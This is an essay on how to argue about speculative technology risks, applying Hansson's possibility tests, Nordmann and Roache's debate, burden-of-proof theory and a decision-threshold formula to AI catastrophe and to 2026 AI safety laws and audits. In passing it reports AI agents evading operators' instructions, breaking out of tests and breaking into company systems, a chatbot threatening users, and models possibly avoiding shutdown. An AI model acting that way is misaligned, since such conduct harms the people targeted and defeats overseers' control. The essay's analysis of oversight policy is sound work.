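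The main reason for caution is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson therefore sets aside a danger that is no more credible for one option than for the others. He also warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has already mentioned, and against picking out the ones that support one's own view. Films encourage the first mistake through good-story bias. Hansson points out in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that the second is especially likely when rich or passionate campaigners are active on only one side.

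Sometimes a speaker can replace a claim that something could happen with evidence of how likely it is. In one of Hansson's examples, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. His friend replies that about half of smokers die early because of smoking. That reply is no longer a mere possibility argument, and the smoker can't answer it by listing other things that could kill him.

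### Two tests

For arguments that people cannot improve in this way, Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, a critic looks for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. Opponents of nanotechnology had warned that armies could attack with flying robots the size of insects. Hansson answers that armies could equally use the robots to spy, and that countries that know more about each other may be less likely to go to war. Opponents could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and defenders could answer that the robots could find terrorists. Hansson does not settle this dispute, but he thinks the test is useful because it makes people examine their assumptions.

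The test of alternative causes is to check whether the effect is just as plausible without the action. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could almost any useful technology. Others supported it because it could make desalination cheap, but nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else. The hope of cheap fresh water was therefore a reason to fund research in general.

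One effect counts as "no less plausible" than another even when nobody can tell which is more plausible, and applying the phrase doesn't require estimating a probability. Where there is evidence, it takes priority. Researchers have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and nobody has found a plausible way for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to cause autism. Hansson grants that science cannot rule out with absolute certainty that the vaccine causes autism. But it also cannot rule out that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it.

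### The tests applied to AI

The table gives one possible objection of each kind to the two arguments about AI.

| Argument | An opposite effect | Another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could destroy us, so fund preparation | Safety research could make companies confident enough to build dangerous systems sooner | Companies could do the same work without public money, to protect their business |
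| Advanced AI could cure disease, so do not slow it | The same AI could help someone design a new disease | Slower development, or narrower AI tools, could lead to the same cures |

An argument that shows only that something could happen is weak, whichever side makes it. A supporter of funding has to name a measure and explain why the objections don't apply to it. One objection is that companies would do the work anyway. Independent audits hold up well against it, because a company cannot audit itself independently. Research holds up less well, because companies have their own reasons to want models that don't break into their customers' computers. The supporter would have to identify research that companies neglect.

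A ban on advanced AI is harder to defend this way, because AI could also save humanity from extinction, for example by helping doctors stop an engineered plague. That would be as important as avoiding extinction by AI, so the mere possibility of catastrophe can't justify the ban. Nor does this show that people should build advanced AI. Hansson notes that when the two effects are equally important, the original argument fails but the opposite conclusion doesn't follow.

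Humanity could also die out without AI, in a nuclear war for instance, as a skeptic might point out. But the danger from AI is specific to AI, whereas the gap between rich and poor was not specific to nanotechnology. AI agents have already looked for ways around their operators' instructions, which missiles don't do.

Supporters of the argument about cures have a good answer to the second test. Slowing AI might only delay a cure, but patients would die while they waited. They should estimate how long the delay would be and how many patients it would affect. They would then be doing what the smoker's friend did, and supporters of slowing AI would have to answer with an estimate of the danger.

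### Five steps and three marks of a serious possibility

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a longer procedure. He argued that attempts to predict the effects of new technologies had failed, and that people should instead study different ways the future might go. The procedure has five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may make some more specific and refute others.
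3. Apply the tests of alternative effects and alternative causes.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Look for a course of action that people will be able to defend in retrospect.

The second step can be quick. In 1969 some people feared that polywater, a supposed new form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth into polywater and destroy all life. Its supposed properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist. The zombie defense budget would also fail at this step, but extinction caused by AI would not, because nobody has refuted it and the break-ins of 2026 have made one part of the story more specific.

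For the fourth step, Hansson suggests three signs that a possibility is serious. The first is novelty, since people have less experience to rely on. The second is that the harm has no limit in space or time. The third is interference with a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem, which may not return to its old state.

A catastrophe caused by self-improving AI would have all three marks. It would be new, it could spread anywhere because software can be copied, and it would disrupt the systems that supply food and power. But a plague of zombies would have all three too, so having the marks can't make up for failing the scientific check. The marks are useful for ranking possibilities that have passed the check, but they don't measure probability. Fraud committed with AI has fewer of the marks than extinction does, because it is an old crime with a new tool, but it is already happening.

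Hansson calls the last step hypothetical retrospection (*Hypothetical Retrospection*, 2007). A person imagines that one of the possible futures has come about and evaluates the decision from there, using the values they hold now. For example, a legislator could imagine that an AI system has caused a disaster that cheap monitoring would have caught. She could then imagine that no disaster ever threatened and that a ban deprived patients of 20 years of new medicines. Paying for monitoring looks defensible in both futures. The ban looks bad in the second, and whether she could still defend it would depend on how good her reasons were when she voted.

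### Nordmann's objection

Other critics would object to spending so much time on imaginary futures. In *If and Then*, a paper about plans to enhance human bodies and minds, Nordmann (2007) accused both supporters and opponents of inventing an incredible future and then arguing about whether it was good.

Nordmann, a philosopher of science, thought the grammar of such arguments misleads readers. A sentence opens with an "if" about something that may never happen and continues with a "then" about what must be done now. By the end, the reader has forgotten the "if". For example, if people could ever conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann complained that this gets shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder.

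A graph can also hide the "if" in a forecast. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralyzed people spell out words using signals from their brains. According to the minutes, the devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, some four years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020. But two measurements aren't enough to establish the pattern of growth. Adding the same amount each year would bring the speed to about 22 letters a minute by 2020, while multiplying it by 20 every four years would bring it to nearly 180,000.

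He contrasted this with global warming. People who heard that the Netherlands would be underwater if the trend continued asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, rather than debating the ethics of underwater life. The forecast also did not depend on a scientific breakthrough that nobody had made.

One of Nordmann's targets was Bostrom's argument that any picture of the world in 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as saying that we should take something seriously if nobody can be sure it is impossible. That is a little unfair, because Bostrom was asking readers to think about a possibility, which takes far fewer resources than preparing for it.

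Nordmann would reply that even thinking about a scenario uses up ethical concern, which he called a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) described ethicists worrying about privacy in a world where machines could read thoughts, while most writers on nanotechnology overlooked deep-brain stimulation. This existing treatment helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter people's moods and even their personalities.

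Nordmann accepted some uses of fiction. He thought a story about immortality could help people work out what they want from life, as long as nobody mistook it for a forecast.

### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, set out her main argument as follows:

1. Some speculative possibilities may be great harms or great goods.
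2. People ought to find out which possibilities are harmful and which are beneficial, so that they can avoid the harms and pursue the goods, and this requires ethical analysis.
3. Therefore, people ought to give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

King and colleagues, who mostly side with Nordmann, accept the first premise. In support of the second, Roache argues that ethicists who wait for problems to arrive can't help steer science away from them. She points out that people had to imagine carbon capture before anyone could develop it. King and colleagues answer that carbon capture was a response to global warming, which was already a problem, so Nordmann could approve of it. But they accept that solving a present problem can require speculating about solutions.

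They object most strongly to the step from the premises to the conclusion. If only some possibilities deserve attention, somebody has to find out which, and they think this would mean examining every possibility, however unlikely. There are too few ethicists for that. But a hospital can decide whom to treat first without fully examining every patient. Similarly, a quick check, such as Hansson's two tests, can eliminate many possibilities and leave time for a closer look at the rest. Roache's argument supports this kind of sorting, though it does not show how much time any one possibility deserves.

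Roache also denied that people should ignore possibilities known to be very unlikely. One of her examples was a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together, in case it destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows only that the people who brought it were worried. Hansson adds the scientific answer, which is that particles with at least as much energy strike the Earth from space all the time without destroying it. Someone had to consider the danger to find that answer, but once they had it, nobody needed to spend more on the problem.

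Her example of a child trapped in a cave is harder to dismiss. Most people would send a rescue team even if the child was probably dead. King and colleagues respond that if children were trapped in several caves and there were too few rescuers, the rescuers should go first to the children they are most likely to save. This is reasonable if the children would all benefit equally. But if one cave held a thousand children, even a small chance of saving them could justify going there first. People who worry about extinction think they are in that position.

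Roache's last example was a future in which no antibiotic works. She said this was not yet a problem, because doctors still had drugs for the relevant diseases. King and colleagues correctly replied that resistant bacteria were already killing people, so research on alternatives would help patients now as well as later. This is a good argument for choosing measures that address both a present problem and a future one, such as monitoring AI agents.

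The two sides are not far apart. Roache agrees that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth the time. King and colleagues agree that an improbable future can be important enough to deserve attention now, but they would still give present and imminent problems priority unless there is a good reason not to.

Each side can also cite a real case. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. The medical revolution that its leader, Francis Collins, had imagined for 2010 did not arrive on time, but King and colleagues think the early work was useful because it led to rules on matters such as how employers and insurers use genetic information. Speculation was less helpful to nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that copy themselves until they have turned the world into "grey goo". By 2004 he was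 complaining that fear of this old scenario was interfering with research. It is hard to see what anyone gained by preparing for grey goo, whereas the ethicists who studied genetics were preparing for something that could do some good even if it came late.

### Machine intelligence since 2007

One of the dubious "if and then" arguments on Nordmann's own list was that if machines came to act more and more for themselves, people would have to change criminal law to hold the machines responsible. That future was hard to believe in 2007, but the "if" has largely come true. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked a company without anyone's permission, so lawyers can now ask who is responsible for a real break-in. They may well decide that the agents' owner is responsible, in which case the law would not need the change that Nordmann mocked.

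Nordmann also offered a way to recognize reasonable extrapolations without judging how likely they are. One sign, he wrote, is that somebody is using the vision to justify research that is being funded now. Superintelligence meets this criterion, because leading AI companies are paying researchers to develop it. Nordmann would then have people ask whether the companies' promises are credible, what problem superintelligence would solve, and why anyone should accept it. These questions could justify audits and public hearings, but not detailed planning for life under a machine government.

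The test is weak, since investors can pay for research that has no chance of success. It also applies only to what the companies hope to build, and nobody is seeking money to cause human extinction. The comparison with global warming is more helpful. Break-ins by AI agents could increase without any breakthrough if there were more agents and security remained careless, so people can study the trend and try to stop it. Extinction still depends on the large assumption that someone will build a system capable of defeating humanity. Supporters of spending can acknowledge that assumption by saying what would show that such a system was getting closer.

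Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's criticism to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and a considerable share linked the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, autonomous or something similar. Agents can break into computers whether or not they are conscious, so those papers made the danger depend on a harder question than necessary. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions that would have to hold before it could happen, such as who owns the systems and how society uses them.

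This is good advice, but their review does not show that the danger is imaginary. They searched for papers in September 2024, well before the break-ins, and left out the blogs and books where, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place. They also say no one can prove or disprove these futures. That may be true of a whole scenario, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a model tries to avoid being shut down.

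### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other concerns

Nordmann's complaint about scarce concern is now a common objection to talk of AI catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls it the Distraction Argument, the claim that a focus on hypothetical catastrophes diverts attention and resources from the harm AI is doing now. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher David Thorstad added that technology companies use the subject to look responsible and so escape pressure over present harms.

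Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, who lived in the United States and Britain according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The researchers then compared how concerned participants were about the different risks.

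People who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about it and remained just as concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. Even after reading the headlines, they were much more worried about the present problems than about extinction.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes ordinary readers stop caring about discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi stated their hypotheses and methods in advance, and the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects. But reading a few headlines differs from following the news for a year. An editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has to move another story inside, where readers may miss it and so never worry about it.

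The experiments also don't settle Nordmann's original complaint, which was about how ethicists spend their time. A reader can worry about extinction and fraud at once, but a researcher can't spend the same year on both, and a government can't spend the same money twice. The participants were not dividing a budget, so their answers can't show what legislators or foundations would cut. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

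Fear of catastrophe appears to influence governments. Bareis and colleagues mention a California bill that would have made companies responsible for reducing the risk of catastrophe from models that did not yet exist. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Critics complained that such bills drew attention away from present problems. To show this, they would have to identify a measure against a present harm that failed because legislators were busy with the bill.

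Money for preventing AI catastrophe could come from a foundation's pandemic budget or a new tax rather than from work on present harms. Some of it might pay for both, since an auditor who looks for signs that a model is deceiving its makers can also check whether it discriminates against job applicants. To find out what usually happens, researchers could check the records of governments and foundations to see which grants shrank when they began funding work on AI catastrophe.

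## Who has to prove what

A supporter of spending on AI risk may point out that nobody has shown advanced AI to be safe, and a skeptic may answer that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Both can be right, so the conclusion depends on which of them has the burden of proof. In *Burden of Proof* (1988), the philosopher Douglas Walton defined that burden as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other.

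In one of Walton's examples, a customer says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's but has lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books don't mention the dress. The judge rules against her because customers have to show a receipt. If she argued that she must have left the dress because the cleaner can't prove otherwise, she would commit the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. Both conclusions rely on missing evidence, but the judge also has a rule about who should have supplied it. People who argue about AI often argue from ignorance too, because they have not agreed on such a rule.

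### Producing reasons and persuading

Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof. Prakken and Sartor explain in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* that a party with the burden of production must offer enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding, and loses on that issue at once if it offers none. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge or jury is still in doubt at the end. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the reasons must be, is low for the burden of production, sometimes just a "scintilla of evidence". For the burden of persuasion, Walton lists three standards: a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

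The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different people. In a murder trial, a defendant who claims self-defense must first produce some evidence of it. Once he has, the prosecution must persuade the jury beyond reasonable doubt that he was not defending himself.

Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which no law assigns. A party bears this burden whenever that party would probably lose if the argument stopped there, so it can shift back and forth many times. Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, people who expected AI agents to stay within their instructions didn't need to say much to defend that view, but now they have to explain the break-in. It had much less effect on the argument about extinction, where people who predict disaster still bear most of the burden.

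*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) acknowledges that scholars disagree about how far the legal model of the burden of proof fits ordinary argument. A trial has a judge and a fixed charge, but people arguing about AI can change the claim in dispute halfway through without anyone noticing.

### Four claims about AI

Much of the confusion comes from treating four claims as one.

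| Claim | Who usually makes it | What that person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will cause a catastrophe" | Some researchers and campaigners | A route to disaster, and reasons to think that people will fail to block it |
| "AI will not cause a catastrophe" | Some officials, executives and columnists | Reasons to think that every serious route will fail |
| "This program deserves money" | Whoever asks for the money | That the danger is probable enough, that the program would reduce it, and that the money would not do more good elsewhere |
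| "This system is safe to release" | The company that built it | That its tests looked for the relevant dangers and would probably have found them |

Each of these claims needs its own proof. A campaigner who can't show that AI will cause a catastrophe may still be able to show that a particular audit is worth its fee. Similarly, a company that can show its current model is safe has not shown that its next one will be.

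Walton distinguishes a dispute, in which each side must defend a thesis, from a difference of opinion, in which one side only doubts. A skeptic who says "I'm not convinced" needs only to find weaknesses in the other side's case. Vice President Vance took on a burden of proof when he flatly denied that AI would become Skynet. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has to explain why the figure is not 0.05%, but does not have to prove that disaster is coming.

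People often take on a heavier burden of proof than they need to. Walton repeats a warning from the 19th-century writer Richard Whately, who compared such people to an army that leaves a fort it could have held and loses in the open field. A skeptic makes this mistake by trying to prove that no machine could ever be dangerous, and a supporter of audits makes it by trying to prove that humanity is doomed.

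Requests for money raise a further question about the burden of proof, because deciding what to do is different from persuading someone of a fact. Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, found that hardly anyone had studied how the burden works when people deliberate. The usual view since then has been that people must defend an option they recommend, but not one they only propose. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, argue instead that someone who says "we might do this" must be ready to show that it is possible, including that people could carry it out and that it could serve the purpose, while someone who says "we should do this" must show that we should. By this standard, anyone who proposes a research program to make superintelligence controllable must already be able to say what the researchers would do first.

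### The case for putting the burden on people who warn

Walton quotes a maxim from legal scholars, "He who asserts must prove." Anyone can invent an unlimited number of dangers like the zombie apocalypse, so it is fair to ask people who warn of a danger to produce some evidence before others spend time on it. Once they have done so, the maxim does not settle who has to persuade whom, because "AI is safe" is also an assertion.

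A second maxim, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The less probable a claim is at the start, the higher the likelihood ratio its evidence needs. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a low starting probability seems reasonable.

But a clean record can mislead. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and that those successes encouraged people to neglect warnings. Human extinction also couldn't appear in our record, because nobody would have survived to record it. The maxim is also about what to believe, and people often have good reason to guard against dangers they don't believe in, as when a family buys fire insurance without expecting the house to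 burn down.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that estimating the probability of such a risk "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. They conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates. This is a serious objection to presenting 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to calling the risk negligible, which is also an estimate.

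The argument from opportunity cost is harder to answer. Money for AI safety could pay for vaccines, and the people who would have received them have no say in the decision. Anyone who asks for public money therefore has to show that their program is better than the alternatives. But a department that wants public money to build faster AI has the same burden of proof.

### The case for putting it on people who build or reassure

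AI companies impose a risk on people who never agreed to it and collect much of the profit, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the companies. American law puts that burden on drug manufacturers, who have to show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Critics reply that regulators who ask for too much proof also harm patients by keeping good drugs from them. A drug has a stated use, but people use language models for almost anything, so no company can prove that its model is safe in general. It would be fairer to make the company show which dangers it looked for, how it looked, and what it would do if it found them.

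Companies also have the information. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that occasionally threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the failure, which would have helped other researchers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders could not have produced those warnings as evidence at the time.

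This argument is strongest for systems that exist. Companies know more than the public about a model they are about to release, but they have no tests of a superintelligence that nobody has built. The argument also has to account for companies' incentive to avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an employee describes a possible design fault in an email, an opponent may use it in court. If the law punishes a company only for dangers it has written down, its lawyers will tell it to write less. A useful rule would therefore require companies to look for dangers and record what they find.

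The last premise is that some errors cannot be reversed. A government that pays for a pointless audit loses the fee, but extinction is permanent. Walton says a physician in an emergency should "err on the side of life" and presume that the patient is in danger if the situation is unclear. He adds that the downsides of acting must be acceptable. Caution can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a delayed cure.

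### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before there is proof of it. In the mildest versions, such as the one governments agreed to in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strongest versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it will do no serious harm.

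The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions. If a country gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents, it may burn more coal. If regulators hold back a drug because of possible side effects, they may leave sick people untreated. He thought the principle seems usable only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

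A strong precautionary principle would forbid a company from releasing an advanced AI model, because the model might escape the company's control. It would also forbid the company from withholding the model, because hospitals and power plants might need it to defend themselves against hackers.

Sunstein's objection does not apply to the mild versions of the precautionary principle, and he supported a narrower rule for catastrophic risks. Supporters of caution can also answer that the dangers on the two sides are not equally bad or equally probable. That is often true, but their argument then depends on comparing the dangers rather than on the principle.

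### How probable a danger has to be

A short calculation makes the comparison explicit. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, and suppose that a proposed measure would prevent the harm. There are two ways to go wrong. In a false alarm, people take the measure and the danger was never real, which costs them C. In a miss, they do nothing and the danger was real, which costs them M. The average cost of each policy is:

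- Acting: (1 − p) × C
- Not acting: p × M

Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + M) > C, and so:

p > C / (C + M)

If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 99, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1%. At 2%, the expected loss is 0.98 from acting and 1.98 from not acting. At 0.5%, it is 0.995 from acting and 0.495 from not acting, so it is better to do nothing.

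The same formula fits the standards of proof that courts use. In a civil case, a wrong decision for either side is about equally bad, so C equals M and the threshold is 50%, which is what "more probable than not" means. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for convicting is 10/11, or about 91%.

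It also shows why the same danger can justify one measure and not another. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 999 units. Monitoring that costs 1 unit is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A long pause in AI development that costs 111 units needs a probability above 10%, and a permanent ban that costs 999 needs one above 50%. A legislator who puts the risk at 5% should therefore vote for the monitoring and against the pause and the ban.

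These figures assume that the measure always works. If it would prevent the catastrophe only one time in ten, acting saves a tenth of M, and the threshold becomes C / (C + 0.1M). With a C of 1 and an M of 99, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. A supporter who has shown that the danger is more probable than 1% may therefore still have much to prove. The formula can also only be used to decide whether to adopt a measure with a fixed price, not how large a budget should be.

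### A low bar is still a bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This matches the formula, in which the threshold falls as M rises. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it misses as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts as few innocent people as possible. Price concludes that when one kind of error does more harm than the other, the burdens of proof should be unequal too.

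He illustrates the danger of forgetting this with the *Challenger* launch. The day before the launch, engineers at the booster rocket supplier warned that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. The supplier's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The launch went ahead, and seven people died. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers who spoke to the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

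For AI, Price proposes a standard closer to that of airlines, which have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to humanity. He infers that anyone who wants to set the concern aside, even an expert, needs an exceedingly strong case. He calls the *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of "AI doomsday" little short of reckless.

The comparison with airlines has problems. The airline rate is per flight, and it is not clear what would count as one flight of AI. Nobody could show that the risk from a new technology is below one in 10 million, because the chance of a mistake in their argument would be larger than that. If governments required such proof before allowing anyone to build AI, the rule would work like a strong precautionary principle, and Sunstein's objection would apply. Price mainly discusses whether to take the concern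 seriously, and his reasoning is much more convincing on that question. Listening to Stuart Russell and other scientists, and paying some people to check their arguments, costs very little, so the bar should be low.

A film does not meet even a low standard of proof. If the threshold is 1% and *The Terminator* has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, from the more generous of the earlier examples, a person who started at 0.5% would be at about 0.56% after counting the film, which is still too low. A person who started at 2% would already be above the threshold. The film would change the decision only for someone who started between about 0.89% and 1%, and with a likelihood ratio of 1 it would not change anyone's decision.

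Some people try to get around this by treating extinction as infinitely bad. That lowers the threshold to zero, so the risk from AI exceeds it, but so do the risk from zombies and the risk that the safety measure itself will somehow cause an extinction.

### Does uncertainty favor going ahead?

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radically new technology, just as nobody in the 15th century could foresee what the printing press would do. He regarded extinction caused by AI as one distant possibility among many, and did not think it should especially impress people. He favored going ahead with AI, partly because he doubted anyone could hold it back and partly because a rival such as China might take the lead.

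Scott Alexander, the blogger who later rewrote *AI 2027*, accused Tyler Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He imagined astronomers spotting an enormous alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

If the threshold for acting is 1%, a person who refuses to act has to think that the probability is below 1%. The reasoning Alexander attacked is wrong because "nobody knows" does not support such a fairly confident opinion. It does not support a figure above 1% either. Counting possible outcomes does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how they are listed. Someone who lists two, that AI will destroy humanity or that it won't, gets a 50% chance of destruction, while someone who lists ten possible futures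 could get 10%.

Alexander's starship is frightening because we would know that it exists, that its builders have better technology than ours, and that it is heading this way. A skeptic can reply that nobody has sighted an AI equivalent yet. Someone who worries about AI then has to point to evidence, such as the money companies are spending to build superintelligence and the agents that have already broken out of tests.

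Cowen also had a better argument than the one Alexander criticized. If people can't foresee the effects of a technology, they can't foresee the effects of restricting it either, and a plan to save humanity may make things worse. This is a good reason to distrust a permanent ban, but a poor reason to oppose monitoring, which helps people find out what is happening. Cowen later asked people who predict disaster to present their argument as a formal model and submit it to journals. This is a fair request of anyone who gives disaster a high probability. People who confidently predict that AI will be safe have not published such a model either.

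### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

The argument over the burden of proof became political in 2024, over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A writer for the newsletter Transformer noticed that academics, executives and politicians had suddenly started asking for "evidence-based policy". The writer thought they often meant, without saying so, that governments should not act on catastrophic risks until people know more about them.

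The most careful version came that September from seventeen researchers in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks would do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible discoveries, such as a model with a particular dangerous ability, to responses. People who disagree about how likely a discovery is could still agree in advance on how to respond to it.

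Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a harm without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accepted that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but saw it as a reason to adopt process rules now.

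They listed 15 rules of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one, the creation of a government institute that studies AI.

Casper and colleagues wanted to show how calls for evidence can serve an industry, so they put a sentence from Lofgren's letter beside one from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", and asked readers to guess which was which. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but the analogy is weak because scientists already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking causes cancer, while the evidence Lofgren asked for did not exist. Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their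 article did not list. Readers should know about those ties, but they do not show that the seventeen were wrong about the standard of evidence.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policy, and they thought a registry of capable models might be useful. Their main open question was whether governments should require such measures or only encourage them. On that point Casper and colleagues have the better argument, because a measure with a small downside needs only a small chance of being useful. But they are too quick to call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", because they count the extra paperwork but not the secrets that could leak from a government's files. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues wanted would improve the process rules, because legislators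 could say beforehand which findings would lead them to tighten a rule and which to repeal it.

### Where current rules put the burden

American states have since adopted several rules that resemble the ones on the list. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also summarizes California's SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers.

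At the federal level, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that the companies accepted in December.

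| Rule | In force | What developers have to produce | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | Readers of the framework, and whistleblowers whom the law protects |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Readers of the framework, and a state that can impose fines |
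| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Evidence for the auditors | An independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A safety team and a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | An external auditor, whom each company hires by December 31, 2026 |

All four put a burden of production on developers. None of the duties in the table requires a company to persuade an official that a model is safe before releasing it, as a drug manufacturer must. If a company publishes its framework and reports its incidents on time, a regulator who still thinks the next model is dangerous has to make that case herself. She will at least have documents to use as evidence, which people who warned about AI in 2023 mostly lacked.

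The accord is weaker than the state laws in that a company can ignore it without breaking any law, whereas a party with a burden of proof loses something if it fails to meet it. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". As Stan points out, the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with a signed contract and no findings.

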